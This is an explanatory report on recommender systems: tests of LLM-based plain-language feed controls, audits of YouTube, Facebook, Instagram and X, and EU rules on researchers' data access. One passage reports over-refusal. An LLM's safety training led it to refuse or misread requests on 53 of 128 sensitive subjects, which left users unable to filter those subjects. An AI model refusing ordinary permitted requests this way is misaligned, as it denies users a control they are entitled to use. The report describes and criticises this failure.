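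The researchers measured how much a request changed the probability that a random film with the feature named in the request ranks above a random film without it. When an LLM scored the films, this probability rose by 0.048 on average after a request for more of the feature and fell by 0.027 after a request for less. Both changes are statistically significant, but the test treats results from the same ten users as independent, which probably overstates the certainty. Both are also very small. In a list of 100 films, half of them with the feature, a fall of 0.027 moves the average unwanted film down by 0.027 × 50, or a little over one place. If the two kinds of film started out evenly mixed, complete success would move it down 25 places.

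Part of the problem was that the LLM often lacked the information to identify which films a request applied to. It was given only titles and short descriptions, which rarely mention details such as whether a dog dies. The researchers repeated the test with such details added to each film's description. The table shows the results, converted into places in the list.

| Request | Title and description only | With the missing information added |
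|---|---|---|
| More of a genre | 5.5 places up | 8.3 up |
| Less of a genre | 3.3 down | 7.5 down |
| More of a sensitive subject | 1.6 up | 6.1 up |
| Less of a sensitive subject | 0.8 down | 8.6 down |

People who want to avoid a distressing subject have the strongest reason to use such a control, but requests of this kind had the least effect without the extra information. Adding it made the effect ten times as large. A platform could therefore gain a lot by labelling its items in more detail, which the moderation models described earlier could do from a written definition. The test used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a small LLM from 2024, so a current model would probably recognise more films without the extra information.

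A faster method failed more seriously, moving unwanted films up by 2.4 places on average after requests for less of something. It uses an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar numbers, and ranks films by how close they are to the user's description. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of mystery films, even in a request to avoid them, brings the description closer to mystery films. Teams offering plain-language controls should test requests for less separately, because a system can handle requests for more correctly and still do the opposite of what users ask when they want less.

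Safety training caused another failure. The researchers started with 128 sensitive subjects and dropped 53 because the LLM refused or badly misread more than a quarter of the requests about them. These failures were most often on requests to see more of a subject. Refusing to promote graphic imagery may be reasonable, but a control that can't process certain subjects is little use to people who want to avoid them.

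The results did not depend heavily on wording, although stronger phrasing had a stronger effect. Having the LLM rewrite the whole description worked better than adding a sentence to it, perhaps because a rewrite removes statements that contradict the request. The test covered a single ranking and no live users, so it did not measure whether an instruction still works after a month of viewing. On a platform that also learns from behaviour, a typed request could lose its effect over time, as the Commission alleges happens with "not interested".

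### Few users, and wishes that conflict

Even when a control works, few people may use it. Világgazdaság, citing POLITICO, quotes a Commission official as saying that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the unpersonalised feed. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44% of the YouTube users didn't know that the "not interested" button existed.

The 0.2% figure could mean that people are happy with TikTok's personalised feed, that the alternative is hard to find, or some of both. A company could find out by asking a random group of new users to choose between the two feeds, with neither selected in advance, and asking again a month later. The figure is also weak evidence about demand for finer controls, because users have to give up all personalisation to escape one unwanted subject.

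A control has a limited effect on a platform as a whole when few people use it. If 2% of users turn on a setting that halves the dieting videos they see, and they were seeing as many as everyone else, total exposure falls by 1%. The setting may still be well worth having for those 2%, but a company can't cite it as proof that the risk has fallen for the other 98%.

People also want different things at different times. Someone may ask on Sunday morning for no more dieting videos, then watch eight of them on Tuesday night. A recommender that learns from viewing time treats the eight videos as better evidence of what she wants, while one that ranks by stated preference follows the request. She may have changed her mind by Tuesday, so the request shouldn't be permanent. The platform could apply it until she withdraws it, delay the withdrawal until the next morning, and ask after a month whether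 she still wants it. This gives priority to decisions she makes when no tempting video is on the screen. *SteerEval* mentions a similar request, which its tests don't cover, from a user who doesn't want the system to encourage watching more than two films a week.

Explicit wishes can be harmful too. A teenager with an eating disorder might type "more low-calorie meals" and consistently want them. The Commission wants TikTok to follow stated preferences more closely, but a recommender that did so faithfully would give her the sequence of videos the Commission objects to. She would need a limit on repetition that applies by default. A platform could let adults raise that limit for most subjects, but letting children raise it for dieting would defeat its purpose.

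## Measuring a recommender's effects from outside the company

The European Commission could demand internal documents from TikTok, but most outsiders can study a recommender only as its users see it. They can record what it shows people. To show that it caused something, they also have to compare this with what those people would have seen, done or believed without it, which is much harder to find out.

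### What each kind of audit can show

Outside researchers mainly use four designs, sometimes in combination.

| Design | What researchers learn | What they can't learn from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | What the recommender offers an account that behaves in a fixed way | How real people would choose and react |
| Donated browsing data, from people who let software record the pages they visit | What people watched over months or years | What the recommender offered them |
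| Browser extensions | The feed that each person received | What happens in phone apps, or what the feed caused |
| Random assignment of people to feeds | What difference one feed makes compared with another | Effects on everyone else, and effects that take longer than the test |

Studies of YouTube that used automated accounts tended to find biased recommendations, while studies of browsing data suggested that people's own tastes explained what they watched. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* that neither design can show how much bias the recommender causes. Suppose an automated account that always clicks on the top recommendation ends up watching 20% far-right videos. The recommender doubles the share if a person with the same history would have watched 10% without recommendations,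 but halves it if she would have watched 40%. The account can't show what she would have watched. Browsing data show what she watched with recommendations, but not what YouTube offered her.

### Replaying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two designs using "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that start as copies of a real person. From the browsing data of 87,988 Americans, they selected 125 YouTube histories of 120 videos each. The viewers watched almost only centrist channels in 32 of these histories and varying amounts of far-right content in the other 93. Far-right histories made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have contained only one or two.

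For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations by fixed rules. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one chose at random from the top 30 there, and one chose at random from the top 15 on the home page.

The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 points. The standard deviation between videos is 0.08 points, so ten extra far-right videos widened the gap by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. Another test with far-left histories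 gave similar results.

The researchers also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when an account's viewing changes. Accounts played 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewing history and then switched to a centrist one. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, however long the earlier history was. The home page adapted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

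This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not, by themselves, pull people towards the extremes in early 2023. It is weaker evidence for Hosseinmardi and colleagues' conclusion that people watched what they did because of their own preferences. The people in the data had used YouTube before the study, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the preferences that the method counts as their own. The automated accounts also chose videos without regard to their content. If 3 of 30 suggestions are far-right, an account that clicks at random will pick a far-right video 10% of the time on average, but a person who wants one can pick one every time. The recommender would then be making extreme videos easy to find for the people most drawn to them, and the comparison would still suggest that it makes people's viewing less extreme.

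The accounts also went through months' worth of viewing in two or three days, and the data covered only desktop computers. YouTube had changed its recommender substantially in 2019, and nobody outside the company can run the old version to test whether earlier warnings about it were right.

### A copy of YouTube with slanted suggestions

Automated accounts have no opinions, so they can't show whether recommendations change minds. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on people. They built a website that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations, but they controlled the mix of views recommended. In three experiments, on gun control or the minimum wage, each participant watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. For a randomly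 chosen group, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, compared with two of the four for everyone else.

People's choices followed the suggestions, but their opinions hardly changed. With the slanted version, the liberal share of the videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher for liberals and 12 points lower for conservatives. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted suggestions shifted conservatives by 0.03 and one group of moderates by 0.05 in one of the minimum wage experiments. They had no other significant effects on policy opinions. A shift of 0.03 is equivalent to 12% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

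A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea that a recommender serves increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The sequences that became more extreme had no additional effect.

Liu and colleagues point out that their sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, while the median exposure in comparable persuasion experiments was 101 seconds. But the two groups' viewing differed by much less than that. Of the four videos, someone who chose at random would watch only about half a video more from the first video's side with slanted suggestions than with balanced ones. At under five minutes per video, that is about two minutes. Such a small difference would be unlikely to change many opinions even if the videos were persuasive. The results count against the claim that a slanted recommender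 converts people in one sitting, but the researchers acknowledge that they provide little evidence about the effects of a year of such recommendations.

### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Testing longer exposure requires changing feeds that people use every day. Meta allowed academics to do this around the 2020 American presidential election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led an experiment in which some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the ranked one. The table uses figures from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Its last column is calculated from the percentage changes reported there.

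| Type of content | Average share of feed | Approximate share in the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political content, Facebook | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil posts, Facebook | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Posts in the chronological feed were therefore more polite but less reliable. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day on Facebook than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so removing the ranking cut time on Facebook by about a fifth. Participants with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead, according to Fortune (2023). If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to their time on Facebook, they still saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources than participants with the ranked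 feed.

Despite these changes, the researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, disagreement over issues, or feelings about the other party. Two companion experiments also left political attitudes unchanged. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and left participants less informed about the news. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users.

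Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, people also get political information elsewhere, and the platforms may already have had their effect over many years.

### What Meta changed during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticised the experiment for not accounting for temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its ranking after the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the study, participants with the ranked feed therefore had a version that did more than usual to limit such claims.

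Suppose that untrustworthy sources normally make up 3.5% of the ranked feed, that emergency measures cut this to 2.6%, and that a chronological feed contains 4.4%. Turning off the ranking would then raise the share by 69% during the emergency, but by only 26% in normal times. Anyone who took the 69% as typical would greatly overestimate how much Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation.

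The effect of the emergency measures on the findings about attitudes is harder to determine. If ordinary ranking polarises people partly by spreading false claims, the experiment was less likely to detect this, because Facebook was suppressing some of those claims at the time. If ranking has no such effect, the measures would have made little difference. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, the researchers accepted in their reply that the results "might have been different" had Facebook changed its algorithm differently. That is fair, but readers can't infer from it what effect the normal ranking would have.

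According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Wagner had earlier called the collaboration "independence by permission". Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. Those terms protected what the academics could write but didn't keep the ranking fixed during their study.

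The dispute also bears on how well a company can control its recommender. If Bagchi and colleagues are right that the emergency measures worked, Facebook could reduce misinformation within weeks when it chose to.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X gives its users a choice between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so researchers can randomise the choice without the company's help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants therefore turned the algorithm on, some turned it off, and the rest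 kept the feed they already used.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Turned algorithm on | Algorithmic throughout | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
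| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table, while turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, people who turned the algorithm on were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This shift is small, since a random person from the first group would be more conservative than a random person from the second about 53% of the time.

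A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another doesn't prove that the two effects differ, because the second group may have been too small to show an effect. Here, however, the second group was about three times larger than the first. The effect of turning the algorithm off was 0.02 on the combined measure, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If turning it off had fully reversed the effect of turning it on, the result would have been −0.12, far outside that interval.

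Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to measure differences between groups reliably.

### Why turning it off did not undo the change

To see what the algorithm had changed, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts by political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% of the chronological one, while posts by news organisations made up 11.3%, compared with 26.7%.

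People who turned the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people assigned to stay on the chronological feed. The size of this difference is uncertain because the estimate comes from the minority who ran the extension, but it shows how an effect could persist after people switch back to the chronological feed.

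Suppose a user follows 50 accounts that each post once a day. The algorithm recommends five activists who each post ten times a day, and she follows them. When she turns the algorithm off and returns to the chronological feed, 50 of the 100 posts in it each day still come from accounts the algorithm recommended.

In control terms, the feed setting is an input, while the list of followed accounts is part of the state. Removing an input stops it from changing the state further but doesn't restore the earlier state. To restore the earlier feed when a user turns the setting off, a platform would also have to reverse the follows, for instance by listing the accounts the user followed from recommendations and offering to remove them. Even that might not restore the user's earlier opinions.

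The experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it. No participant turned the algorithm on and then off again. Those who turned it off had been using it before the study, and people who choose a chronological feed are slightly older, have more education and more often use X for news than those who keep the default. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they accept that other traits, such as a desire for control, could partly explain it.

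New follows may explain only some of the persistence. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, while the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by 7.4. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, which the 3.7 points would miss. Others may have changed their minds because of posts they saw, and then had no reason to change back. Researchers could separate these explanations with a longer experiment that turns the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off for seven. They would restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half of the participants and compare how many people in each half returned to their earlier opinions.

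Another result in the table suggests the effect may build up and then level off. After seven weeks, 40.9% of people who had turned the algorithm on lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along. If most of the effect comes early, experiments on long-time users will tend to miss it.

### Why the studies give different answers

Much of the conflict between the Meta and X results comes from comparing different changes. Both experiments turned ranking off for people who were used to it, and neither found that this changed their political attitudes. Only the X experiment also turned ranking on. The Meta result therefore can't show that ranked feeds have no political effect, although Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented it as finding "no detectable impact" on polarisation, attitudes or beliefs.

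Results also depend on which outcome is measured. In the University of St.Gallen's summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), the researchers who studied X suggest that opinions on current issues shift more easily than party identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Effects are even easier to detect in surveys about reactions to single posts. Milli and colleagues found that tweets selected by Twitter's engagement ranking made readers feel worse about the other political side immediately after reading them, but they note that this effect may not last. Piccardi and colleagues changed how warmly people felt about the other party within days, but they re-ranked posts specifically by hostility, which switching to a chronological feed doesn't do.

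Ranking may also have less influence on whom users follow on Facebook than on X. X's algorithm shows users posts from strangers, whom they can follow with one click, while Facebook connections more often start with people who already know each other. None of these experiments tested this difference directly.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's recommendations with what partisan viewers went on to choose, while Gauthier and colleagues compared recommendations with posts from accounts people already followed. The same recommender could look moderate by the first comparison and slanted by the second.

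The X experiment also doesn't show why the feed leaned right. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative in that setting. In another country, the same ranking could favour the left. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects also depend on the owner's preferences. An outside experiment can measure the lean, but distinguishing these causes would require evidence from inside the company.

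None of the experiments measures how ranking changes what people post, a limit that Milli and colleagues point out in the Meta study. Both groups of participants saw posts by people who were already writing for an audience with ranked feeds, as in Facebook's own tests of its 2018 change.

### How long a finding holds

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 and published it in February 2026. By then, X had replaced most of its hand-made features with a model based on Grok, and it has since published new weights. Their estimate of how far the algorithmic feed leaned right describes a system that no longer exists. Other platforms change just as much. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that, according to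 a later paper from the 2020 project, an intervention tested in that paper "is no longer possible" there.

Findings about mechanisms probably stay true longer than findings about amounts. The share of conservative posts in a feed can change overnight if X changes a weight or model in its recommender. But as long as X recommends strangers and lets people follow them, its algorithm will affect which accounts users follow, and so what they see in the chronological feed, whichever political views it promotes.

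Outsiders could also detect changes during a study by running the same automated accounts every day alongside the human participants, with fixed histories and fixed rules for clicking. Suppose the share of political posts in these accounts' feeds stays between 14% and 16% for a month and then drops to 9% in one day. Either the news or the ranking has changed, and comparing the accounts' chronological feeds would help show which. With this method, Guess and colleagues would have known to analyse the weeks before and after the change separately, though they still would not have known what the normal ranking would have done. A platform could make this much easier by publishing the date of every major ranking change.

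### Researchers' access to data in the EU

Bagchi and colleagues hope that the EU's Digital Services Act will give researchers more power to check such systems. Article 40(12) of the Act requires the largest platforms to give publicly available data to qualifying researchers who study risks to society in the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for three breaches of the Act, including its failure to provide this access. This was the Commission's first fine against a very large platform under the Act.

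The Commission did not publish its decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) summarises the decision's account of researchers' access to data. In the autumn of 2023, X offered them a commercial service that cost up to 5,000 dollars, a free one limited to 1,500 posts a month, and an email address that it hadn't publicised. The browser extension in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment recorded about 268,500 posts for each type of feed, a number that would have taken about 15 years to collect through the free service.

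X later created an application form, but the company approved nobody before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by that May. It turned some people down only because they were based outside the EU, even though they planned to study risks inside the EU. Successful applicants could access up to a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's old academic programme.

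More access to public posts would not be enough to audit a recommender. A public post shows what someone wrote and how many people liked it, but not whose feeds it appeared in or where it ranked. The internal data promised to vetted researchers under the Act could include records of both. But records of an ordinary week contain no random assignment, so even with complete logs, researchers would still face the problem that Hosseinmardi and colleagues set out to solve.

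The Act also requires large platforms to offer EU users a feed without profiling, which may help researchers more because they can randomise who uses it on any of these platforms. They could pay volunteers to use one feed or the other, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, without asking the company for anything. By starting with new users, they could measure the effect of turning personalisation on before years of use have shaped whom people follow.

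Researchers would still have to record what each feed contained, but X's terms of service ban scraping, the automated collection of pages. The Commission considers such techniques necessary for studying how X's recommender works. Gauthier and colleagues used scraping to collect the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. If X had strictly enforced the ban, they could still have found that turning the algorithm off didn't reverse its effects, but they would have lost most of their evidence about why.
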